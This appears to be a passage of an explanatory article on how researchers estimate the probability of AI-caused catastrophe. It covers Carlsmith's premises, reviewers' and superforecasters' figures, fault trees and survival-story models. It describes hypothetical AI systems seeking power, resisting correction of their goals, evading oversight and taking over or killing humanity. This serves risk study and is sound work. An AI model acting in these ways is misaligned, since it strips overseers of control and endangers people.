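Carlsmith added a three-premise version to see whether the number of steps was affecting the result. He kept 65% for timelines, and gave 35% to alignment difficulty without first assuming strong incentives and 20% to the resulting systems disempowering people on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. He conceded that this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

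### How easily the total moves

Modest changes to two premises double the total. Raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 60% and disempowerment from 40% to 55% gives 10.6%. Making three smaller changes, to 80% for timelines, 55% for alignment difficulty and 50% for disempowerment, gives 10.9%. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith about catastrophe but was ten points more pessimistic about each of the other five premises would get 12%, and someone ten points more optimistic about those five would get 1.8%.

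Carlsmith ran a similar test with low and high values for his premises, and the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. A probability of 46% for every premise would give the lower figure, and 86% would give the higher one. His own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The 5% estimate is therefore reliable only to an order of magnitude at best, and the upper end of the range makes even that doubtful.

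In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving reasons or new probabilities for the premises. Even if he had become certain of both timelines and incentives, with the other four probabilities unchanged, the product would have been 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9%. He had originally said he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises, which could make up the difference. Otherwise, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other four premises.

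AI progress has dated Carlsmith's estimates for timelines and incentives more than his other four. In 2021 he thought that existing systems either didn't plan or lacked strategic awareness, which is no longer true of the leading ones. Companies sell agents that plan and carry out long programming jobs, and the language models inside them can discuss what would happen if somebody tried to switch them off. It is debatable whether any system is yet good enough at enough powerful tasks to count as APS, partly because he left the threshold loose. But his 65% for timelines now looks low, given that the date is more than forty years away, and his 80% for incentives looks low because developers are building agents on a large scale. Raising both to 95% and keeping his other numbers gives a product of 8.9%.

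Faster progress also weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about alignment, which was that fifty years is a long time for research on controlling AI's objectives. If APS systems arrive in the next few years, researchers will have had a fraction of that time. The probabilities for high-impact failures and disempowerment depend more on how companies and governments respond, which better AI alone doesn't determine.

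### What other people answered

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it requested rough numbers because it considered even these preferable to words like "plausible". Carlsmith (2021) published twelve of the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, adding the last two in 2022 and 2023. Six came from people who work on AI safety or forecasting: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares. Four came from the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist replied anonymously.

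The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, nearly the same questions. They answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and gave final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results that October in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

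| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
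| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

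The computer scientist skipped one premise and put the total below 0.001%. Soares, who called 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used three steps instead of six. He gave 85% to timelines, 95% to alignment difficulty and 95% to catastrophe given the first two, for a total of about 77%. Seven of the twelve reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5%, and five gave estimates above it.

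Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely to be feasible by 2070, partly because he suspected that people would need to understand an AI's goals to build one at all. If such systems became feasible, his other answers imply a risk of about 17%. The engineer was almost sure that they would become feasible but expected warning shots to prevent a high-impact failure, and the engineer's other answers imply a risk of about 2.5%.

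Timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for most of the spread among the other reviewers too. Lifland's and Garfinkel's totals differ by a factor of about 74, and their answers on alignment difficulty contribute a factor of five. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select AI systems that don't seek power, and he was sceptical of the general argument that AI systems would seek it. Thorstad's extremely low total comes mostly from his answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If he had given both 40%, as Carlsmith did, his total would have been 0.7%, or 32,000 times higher.

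Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He was one of several reviewers who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Lifland similarly argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the framing may bias everyone's estimates downwards.

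The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty but more optimistic about high-impact failures, and these differences nearly cancel. Multiplying their medians gives about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with 13.5% using Carlsmith's original numbers. They were much more confident than he was that people would recover from such damage. Carlsmith gave a 38% chance that it would lead to disempowerment and existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2%.

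Part of the remaining gap reflects a difference in values. The superforecasters' median probability that humanity permanently losing nearly all power to AI would be an existential catastrophe was 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. Carlsmith regards this as largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record carries less weight. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so the disagreement over the disempowerment premise accounts for more of the gap.

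That 0.2% is also a fifth of the 1% the superforecasters gave overall. Medians don't multiply the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. One answers 90% and 10%, another answers 10% and 90%, and the third answers 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, and the median of those is 9%. This effect may explain some of the gap, and some may come from superforecasters whose overall figure was higher than the product of their own answers.

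Their answers to a few extra questions suggest a somewhat higher risk. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The product is 2.4%, though with a much later deadline. Carlsmith notes that 40% for AGI is technically compatible with 80% for APS systems by the same year, because the definitions differ, but he isn't sure they differ enough to explain the gap.

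Carlsmith moved a little towards the superforecasters' estimates but gave no new overall probability. He didn't move further because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, their record on such long-range questions was less proven, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. But he would have become more confident if their numbers had been higher than his, so he thought that, to be consistent, he should become at least a little less confident when they were lower. That reasoning is fair, but it doesn't settle how much less confident he should have become.

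### Cutting the question in different places

In her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, built her estimate from quantities. Her slides begin with a simple argument that there will be very smart AI, it will have goals, those goals will be bad, and so the future will be bad. She thought the last step failed, because the rest of the world might defeat a few AI systems with bad goals. So she asked how much of the world's thinking, which she calls cognitive labour, would go towards bad futures and how much towards good ones.

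Grace expected AI to do far more thinking than people, and so ignored the human share at first. She guessed that 28% of AI's cognitive labour would belong to agents, that those agents could use half of it for their own goals, and that they would also capture 20% of the labour of AI systems that aren't agents. She guessed that half of the agents' goals would be bad. The share going to bad goals is then:

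(0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.14

An average share of 14% doesn't show how often bad goals would get more labour than good ones, so Grace made a rough model of how each quantity might vary and how much labour would go towards good futures. In 27% of the resulting worlds, more cognitive labour went towards bad goals than good ones. She lowered this to 18% because AI systems with different bad goals would hinder one another, and because people might keep control of other resources, such as money and property. Including other scenarios brought her total to 19%, which she said she might change the next day.

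Grace's approach has no step for whether a disaster scales up. Carlsmith asks whether humanity would recover after a trillion dollars of damage, while Grace asks which side would have more thinking available. Her 19% has no deadline, unlike his 5%, so the two estimates don't conflict. A reader who finds it hard to imagine the world after several premises have come true may find her quantities easier to guess, but they are no better supported, and she said she had made them up.

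The philosopher Leonard Dung published a five-premise argument in 2024 that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His premises are that:

1. people will be capable of building AI that is capable of disempowering humanity;
2. if they are capable of building it, they will;
3. if they build it, they will build a misaligned version;
4. the misaligned version will try to disempower humanity;
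5. if it tries, it will succeed.

Dung gave no probabilities, but invited readers to supply their own and treat the product as a minimum.

Dung's last premise is almost true by definition, though it resembles Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. An AI that people could stop wouldn't be capable in Dung's sense, so the doubt that led Carlsmith to give disempowerment 40% belongs in Dung's opening premise. Someone who used Carlsmith's 65% for timelines as the probability of Dung's opening premise and gave the last one 100% would leave out human resistance. Dung's conclusion is disempowerment itself, so he needs no separate premise about whether it would be a catastrophe.

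### What the 5% leaves out

Even as an estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, Carlsmith's product is a minimum, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might build a misaligned system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident even though it didn't look attractive to deploy. A system that fell short of the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith said he might add a percentage point or two for cases like these.

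Carlsmith's estimate leaves out catastrophes caused by people misusing AI, or by misaligned AI that destroys humanity's prospects without seeking power. Lifland, for example, put the probability of all six premises being true at 30%, and the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind at about 35–40%.

The product also excludes any catastrophe after 2070, such as one caused by APS systems that first become feasible in 2071. Under Carlsmith's estimates, if APS systems become feasible by 2070, the risk of catastrophe by that year is 5.1% divided by 65%, or 7.9%.

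## Adding up several routes to catastrophe

A chain of premises like Carlsmith's gives the probability of one route to catastrophe, and a complete P(doom) has to include the others. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts, in which people either lose control of extremely powerful AI or use it as a weapon. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% from loss of control and 3% from AI used as a weapon has a P(doom) between 5% and 8%. It is 8% if the two catastrophes never happen in the same future, and 5% if the second happens only in futures where the first does too.

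Engineers combine routes with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that could produce it. As *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains, the events meet at gates. At an AND gate the failure happens only if every event does, so the chain rule applies. Carlsmith's six premises form one long AND gate. At an OR gate any one event is enough:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

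The subtraction is necessary because P(A) and P(B) both count the futures in which A and B happen together.

Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) is an early fault tree for AI. They didn't know which combination of measures would make a superintelligence's goals safe, so they marked some gates "AND/OR?". The choice of gate can matter more than the inputs. Suppose two safety measures each have an independent 30% chance of failing. If either is enough, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If both are necessary, one failure makes the goals unsafe, and the probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%.

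### Growiec and Prettner's tree

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, avoid the subtraction by drawing a tree whose branches exclude each other. Both are economists, and they wanted to know how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Their tree has four junctions, and each probability assumes that the future has reached that junction:

- **p1** is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. Growiec and Prettner use the term for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people.
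- **p2** is the probability that this AI takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere. This is a broader sense of "takeover" than Christiano's, because the AI may share human values.
- **p3** is the probability that the AI's goals are misaligned when it takes over.
- **p4** is the probability that an AI with good goals at takeover won't correct them later, when circumstances change or a flaw comes to light.

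To illustrate p4, Growiec and Prettner imagine an AI whose operations emit a pollutant whose risks become apparent only over time. People would then want the AI to change course, but it would resist, because any change to its goals would make it harder to achieve its current ones.

Doom, which they define as extinction or permanent disempowerment, can come about in two ways. The AI may be misaligned from the start, with a probability of p1·p2·p3, or it may start out aligned and fail later, with a probability of p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4. No AI can be both aligned and misaligned at the moment it takes over, so the two can simply be added:

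p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

If every input is 0.5, misalignment from the start contributes 12.5% and later failure contributes 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. Leaving out the factor (1 − p3) would count some misaligned AI twice and give 25%. In the remaining 81.25% of futures, transformative AI never arrives (50%), arrives but doesn't take over (25%), or takes over and stays good for people (6.25%). Growiec and Prettner call the last case "cornucopia" because they expect it to bring explosive economic growth that benefits everyone.

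Answering "fifty-fifty" to every question gives 19% only because of how the tree is divided into questions. Someone who merged p3 and p4 into a single question, whether the AI's goals ever go wrong, and answered 0.5 would get 12.5%. The formula also treats doom as certain once an AI refuses correction, although an AI whose original goals never needed correcting would do no harm. A reader who thinks such an AI is likely can account for it by giving p4 a lower value.

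### Similar totals from different beliefs

Growiec and Prettner list nine sets of inputs, with totals from 0.01% to 95%. Three totals fall between 15% and 20%. The last three columns here are calculated from the inputs.

| Scenario | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | P(doom) | P(doom) if transformative AI arrives | P(doom) if AI takes over | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.75% | 37.5% | 75% | 6.25% |
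| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 65% | 10.5% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.2% | 15.2% | 19% | 64.8% |

In "Machines of Loving Grace", transformative AI is certain to arrive but people probably keep control of it. In "Grok Will Know Better", AI probably takes over and probably treats people well. Preventing a takeover would remove all the risk in both cases, but it would also remove some of the chance of cornucopia. With the "Machines of Loving Grace" inputs, it would give up about a 10% chance of cornucopia to avoid a nearly 20% chance of doom. With the Grok inputs, it would give up a 65% chance of cornucopia to avoid a 15% chance of doom. Two people with these beliefs could report almost the same P(doom) and want opposite policies.

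The original table puts a well-known name beside each scenario, with Bengio next to "Radically Agnostic", Amodei next to "Machines of Loving Grace" and Elon Musk next to "Grok Will Know Better". Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of p1 to p4, so they chose the inputs themselves to roughly reproduce each person's published total. They warn readers not to attribute these inputs to the people named. Many combinations of four numbers give the same total, so a match is not evidence that the person holds those beliefs.

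The accuracy of an engineering fault tree depends heavily on separate models of how each component fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds few methods for assigning probabilities to AI catastrophe scenarios or comparing them systematically. Even a carefully drawn fault tree for AI catastrophe can therefore rely on guesses for all its probabilities.

Growiec and Prettner also assign no existential risk from AI to futures without a takeover. They acknowledge that this leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the true total should be higher. A reader can add misuse without double counting by attaching it to a branch that otherwise ends safely. With every input at 0.5, transformative AI arrives without taking over in 25% of futures. If people used it to cause an existential catastrophe in 8% of those futures (an invented figure), the total would rise by 2 percentage points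 to 20.75%.

### How Bengio's 20% fits together

Bengio's own estimate doesn't fit the tree, because he included misuse. His 2023 inputs, 50% for human-level AI within a decade and more than 50% for AI or its users then turning against humanity, multiply to more than 20%, so something else must lower the total. A formula that Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers to anyone making such an estimate suggests what that could be. It has four inputs:

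- **PA:** within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **PB:** if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **PC:** if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **PD:** if either of those things happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

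He combines them like this:

Risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The expression in the middle is an OR gate. Multiplying (1 − PB) by (1 − PC) gives the probability that neither misuse nor misalignment happens, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the probability that at least one does.

If Bengio's 50% was his value for PA, and his "greater than 50%" was his value for the OR gate, then a total of 20% implies that defences have at least a 20% chance of working. That chance is 20% if the OR gate is exactly 50% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20), and 50% if the OR gate is 80% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20). This is a reconstruction, and his 20% may have had other inputs. His value for PA at least agrees with the FAQ, where he gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

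All four inputs assume no relevant change in regulation, so the result does too. Bengio adds that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of a thousand would reduce the risk by almost as much. Suppose a million companies have access and there is a 50% chance that at least one misuses it. If only a thousand had access, the chance would be 1 − 0.5^(1/1000), or about 0.07%, which is roughly 700 times lower. This assumes that the companies act independently and are equally likely to misuse their access, so the reduction would be smaller if regulators admitted the most reckless thousand.

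### Routes that overlap

Bengio's OR gate also assumes that misuse and misalignment are independent once superhuman AI exists. If each has a probability of 40%, adding them gives 80%, which double-counts the futures in which both occur. If they are independent, both occur with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so his formula gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%.

But 64% is still too high if the same conditions make both misuse and misalignment more likely. Suppose half of all futures have strict controls on AI, and misuse and misalignment each have a 10% chance in those futures. In the other half, controls are lax and each has a 70% chance. Overall, each still has a probability of 40%. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9² = 19% under strict controls and 1 − 0.3² = 91% under lax ones, which averages to 55%.

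*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives several reasons to expect this kind of overlap. Competition can weaken safeguards, failures inside organisations can widen access to AI, and people may misuse AI systems that also act autonomously. Splitting the future by a shared cause, as in the example, corrects for this overlap better than assuming independence does, but it requires extra estimates that are no easier to make.

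Another way to prevent double counting is to assume that AI has caused an existential catastrophe and ask which route led to it. In *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021), 75 researchers who work on AI safety or governance did this by dividing 100% among five scenarios and "other scenarios". The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, but individuals disagreed widely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. According to the paper, the scenarios were not cleanly mutually exclusive.

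They also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for a scenario resembling the best-remembered one in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They suggest that some of these respondents may have found it no less plausible than before but come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. The order of events also affects how much safety work on one route can reduce the total risk. Suppose one route has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe by 2040, and another has an independent 50% chance of doing so in the 2040s if humanity is still there. The earlier route accounts for 50 percentage points and the later one for 25, a total of 75%. Eliminating the earlier risk would lower the total by only 25 points, to 50%, because humanity would then be certain to face the later one.

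### Looking for missing routes

In the 2021 survey, "other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the scenarios respondents described under that heading had no public write-up. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control of the future. If that share were right, an estimate covering only such takeovers would have to be doubled to cover every route. Lifland made a much smaller allowance for routes other than Carlsmith's.

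Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, offer a more systematic way to search for gaps. They use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort cases by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. They illustrate each of their five categories with a story:

1. **Nobody intends to kill.** Machines come to dominate the economy, farmland gives way to solar panels, and people starve.
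2. **States intend to kill.** Countries program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and a border violation escalates into a world war.
3. **Institutions intend to kill.** Robotics companies fight their governments, and one company releases a lethal pathogen.
4. **Individuals intend to kill.** Terrorists and their AI systems rehearse an attack on humanity in simulated worlds until they have removed the flaws.
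5. **AI intends to kill.** AI systems seize power, build an economy that doesn't need people, and use the survivors as raw material.

An intention to kill some people is enough to make a case intentional, even if nobody wanted everyone to die. Every omnicide therefore falls into at least one category, though some could fall into several. To make the categories exclusive, Critch and Tsimerman place each case in the first one it matches.

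The same rule works for probabilities. Suppose someone gives 3% to omnicide that states intend and 5% to omnicide that AI intends, with each figure including the 1% for cases where both intend it. Under the rule, states get 3% and AI gets the remaining 4%, for a total of 7%. Putting AI first would give AI 5% and states 2%, for the same total. The rule is therefore reliable for adding up risks, but not for deciding which category deserves the most attention.

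Unlike the list, neither Carlsmith's premises nor Growiec and Prettner's tree includes states, institutions or individuals who use AI to kill. But the list is exhaustive only for killing. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and futures in which people survive without power don't count as omnicide. Other researchers divide the risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes overviews with two, three and four categories. One of these overviews separates decisive catastrophes from those that accumulate gradually. Adding categories from different lists would bring back the double counting.

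Even a complete list of routes doesn't guarantee consistent numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked different AI researchers different versions of a question. The median estimate was 5% among those asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, but 10% among those asked only about the same outcomes resulting from people's inability to control AI. One route can't be more probable than all routes together. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but describing a specific route may have made it seem more likely.

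### Catastrophe, recovery and loss without a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki provide a formula that keeps gradual losses in the total. They write C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and E for an existential outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three outcomes if the catastrophe happens. Then:

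P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

The law of total probability splits the estimate into two cases, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that a catastrophe would lead to an existential outcome. The first case then contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If existential outcomes without a catastrophe add another 3%, the total is 7%. Without a catastrophe, people might hand over one decision after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until they had permanently lost any realistic way to take them back.

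*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides extinction into three stages: a disaster starts, grows into a global catastrophe, and reaches everyone. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) writes this model as a product of three conditional probabilities. The model works well for most extinction risks, since it is hard for everyone to die without a global catastrophe happening first. But it has no term for futures without mass death, so it would miss much of a broader P(doom) like Christiano's, more than half of which comes from such futures.

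Existential outcomes overlap, so multiplying the chances of avoiding each one can give the wrong Q. Extinction also ends human power, for example, so the same futures can appear under both outcomes. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of leading to each of the three outcomes, multiplying gives Q = 0.9³ = 73%, or a 27% chance of an existential outcome. The true chance could be anywhere from 10%, if the three always occur together, to 30%, if no two ever do.

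Existential risk can also fall when Q falls. Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe is 20%, with 16 percentage points for catastrophes from which humanity recovers and 4 for those from which it doesn't. A new warning system cuts the first figure to 6 points and the second to 3. Q drops from 80% to 67% because the remaining catastrophes are worse on average, but the existential risk from catastrophe falls from 4% to 3%.

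## Starting from the ways humanity could survive

Carlsmith, Bengio, and Growiec and Prettner all start from a catastrophe and ask how it could happen. An estimator can instead start with a list of what could save humanity from AI, judge the chance that each item fails given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply those chances. If the list is complete, the product is P(doom), because doom happens exactly when everything on the list fails.

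Both methods would give the same total for someone with perfectly consistent credences. Real people's credences are less consistent, and listing ways to survive brings different possibilities to mind than listing ways to die. Omitting a way to survive also makes the estimate of P(doom) too high, while omitting a way to die makes it too low.

### Two objections to Carlsmith's framing

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Nate Soares and Eli Lifland, thought his six premises framed the question badly, because they make catastrophe look like an unlikely outcome that requires six separate things to happen. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argued that survival is the unlikely outcome because it requires several things to go right. Humanity must solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisations that build AGI must manage it safely, and the world must find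 a way of deploying it that prevents global destruction. He called the risk disjunctive, meaning that failing at any one of these is enough for ruin, and put the chance of ruin at more than 90% "in our lifetimes".

If survival takes three successes, with probabilities s₁, s₂ and s₃, each conditional on the earlier ones, then:

P(doom) = 1 − s₁ × s₂ × s₃

If each success has a 50% chance, P(doom) is 87.5%, and if each has a 46% chance, it is just over 90%. These inputs are invented, but they show how someone could reach a total like Soares's while thinking humanity only slightly more likely to fail than succeed at each problem. Adding requirements raises this total, whereas adding premises lowers Carlsmith's.

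Lifland made a similar complaint by comparing the problem to a strategy board game. Good players look for positions from which they are confident of winning, even if the game is far from over. Carlsmith asks how likely people are to avoid a catastrophe, but Lifland wanted to ask how likely they are to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In one such state, the main developers might have agreed to slow down and use weaker, aligned AI systems to stop anyone from deploying dangerous ones.

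The two questions differ most when there are many developers. Lifland thought readers of Carlsmith's premises tend to imagine a particular AI system, or group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. But stopping that system doesn't end the danger if another company can deploy a similar one a year later. If each of 20 such systems had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

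Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that he could have emphasised this more. He objected to estimating the chance of a good future in general, because misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI would all lower that chance. Lifland accepted that this would make the project harder, but still thought anyone making an estimate needed to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

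### Four survival stories

Neither Soares nor Lifland turned his objection into a full calculation. Cappelen and colleagues did, starting from a two-premise argument that AI will become extremely powerful, and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean capable of threatening humanity's survival. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe two ways for each to fail. They call these survival stories, in contrast to the destruction stories that other estimators use:

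- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it, count against this. AI might not even need to be superintelligent, since millions of human-level systems could threaten humanity if they controlled much of the economy and its weapons.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. The whole world would have to agree to the ban, although developers are in a race in which the winner gets the rewards and everyone bears the risk. A serious AI accident could bring governments round, but the accidents most likely to persuade them are also the rarest.
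- **Alignment:** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity. Indifference to people would be enough. But even an indifferent AI might compete with people for scarce resources or resist their control, and if it simply left for space, companies would go back to building one they could use.
- **Oversight:** Some extremely powerful AI systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. Over the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, even tiny risks accumulate.

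The long horizon makes every story less likely to come true. Many doubts about AI progress, such as whether developers will run out of human-written text for training, concern the next few decades. They could justify a high chance of no extremely powerful AI by 2050, but they are much weaker evidence about the year 4000. Someone estimating P(doom) for 2100 could count a delay until 2101 as a success, and would probably consider all four stories more likely.

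The journal *Philosophy of AI* published the paper with several commentaries. In one of them, Rory Svarc defended alignment by pointing out that countries have conflicting goals without inevitably destroying one another. In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with the point, but reply that countries deter one another because their powers are roughly comparable, and people might have no way of deterring a superintelligence. They argue that this should somewhat lower the estimated chance that alignment succeeds, but don't claim it proves alignment will fail.

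### The calculation

Cappelen and colleagues compare their method to tossing up to four weighted coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next one, and only four tails in a row mean destruction. The probability is:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau) × P(oversight fails | no plateau and alignment fails)

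Each probability is conditional on the earlier stories having failed, so overlaps between the stories don't cause double counting. Suppose governments ban research into extremely powerful AI without knowing that scientific barriers would have prevented such AI anyway. That future counts once, under technical plateau, because the probability of a ban applies only to futures without such barriers.

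Cappelen and colleagues work through five sets of inputs. The middle columns give each story's chance of success if the earlier ones fail.

| Profile | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
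| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of success. Their preprint puts the resulting P(doom) between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%. If every story has a 25% chance of success, P(doom) is 0.75⁴, or 32%. It would be 24% only if each story had a 30% chance.

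Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also misdescribe the gap between the strong optimist and the pessimist. In the preprint, they write that the optimist considers the overall chance of survival 6,561 times higher, and in the published version they still describe the factor as a comparison of survival chances. It compares chances of destruction, which are 65.61% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist. Their chances of survival are 34.39% and 99.99%, which differ by a factor of about 2.9.

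Neither slip affects the main argument that a P(doom) below 5% requires a lot of confidence. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a plateau of either kind. AI then becomes extremely powerful in the other 20% of futures. To keep P(doom) under 5%, humanity must survive through alignment or oversight in more than three-quarters of those futures, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that optimists must hold "quite strong attitudes" towards the individual stories.

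This conclusion is too strong. The 75% is the chance that at least one of alignment and oversight succeeds, which requires only a 50% chance for each. An 80% chance of a plateau requires only about a 55% chance for each kind. Someone who gave all four stories a 53% chance would have a P(doom) of 0.47⁴, or 4.9%. A person can therefore go below 5% without much confidence in any particular story, as long as they are confident that at least one will work.

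The argument is more effective against people who find the challenges to all four stories persuasive. Anyone who gives each story a 30% chance is committed to a P(doom) of 24%, however unlikely doom seems to them. If the four chances are equal, someone whose P(doom) is below 1% must give each story at least about 68%, and someone whose P(doom) is below LeCun's 0.01% must give each more than 90%.

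### One story or several requirements

When an estimate starts from the ways humanity could survive, P(doom) still depends on whether one success is enough or all are necessary, as with Barrett and Baum's safety measures. Three 50% chances give a P(doom) of 12.5% if only one has to succeed, as Cappelen and colleagues assume, and 87.5% if all three do, as Soares assumes.

The two structures are compatible, because a single survival story can have several requirements. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban would require decision-makers to be convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, to judge that the risks outweigh the benefits, and to coordinate with one another. If each has a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of a ban is 0.7³, or 34%. Someone who agreed with Soares could treat his requirements as conditions for alignment or oversight to succeed, and give both stories low chances.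 That person would then disagree with a moderate optimist about whether humanity has several separate chances to survive or one that depends on many things going right.

### How one story affects another

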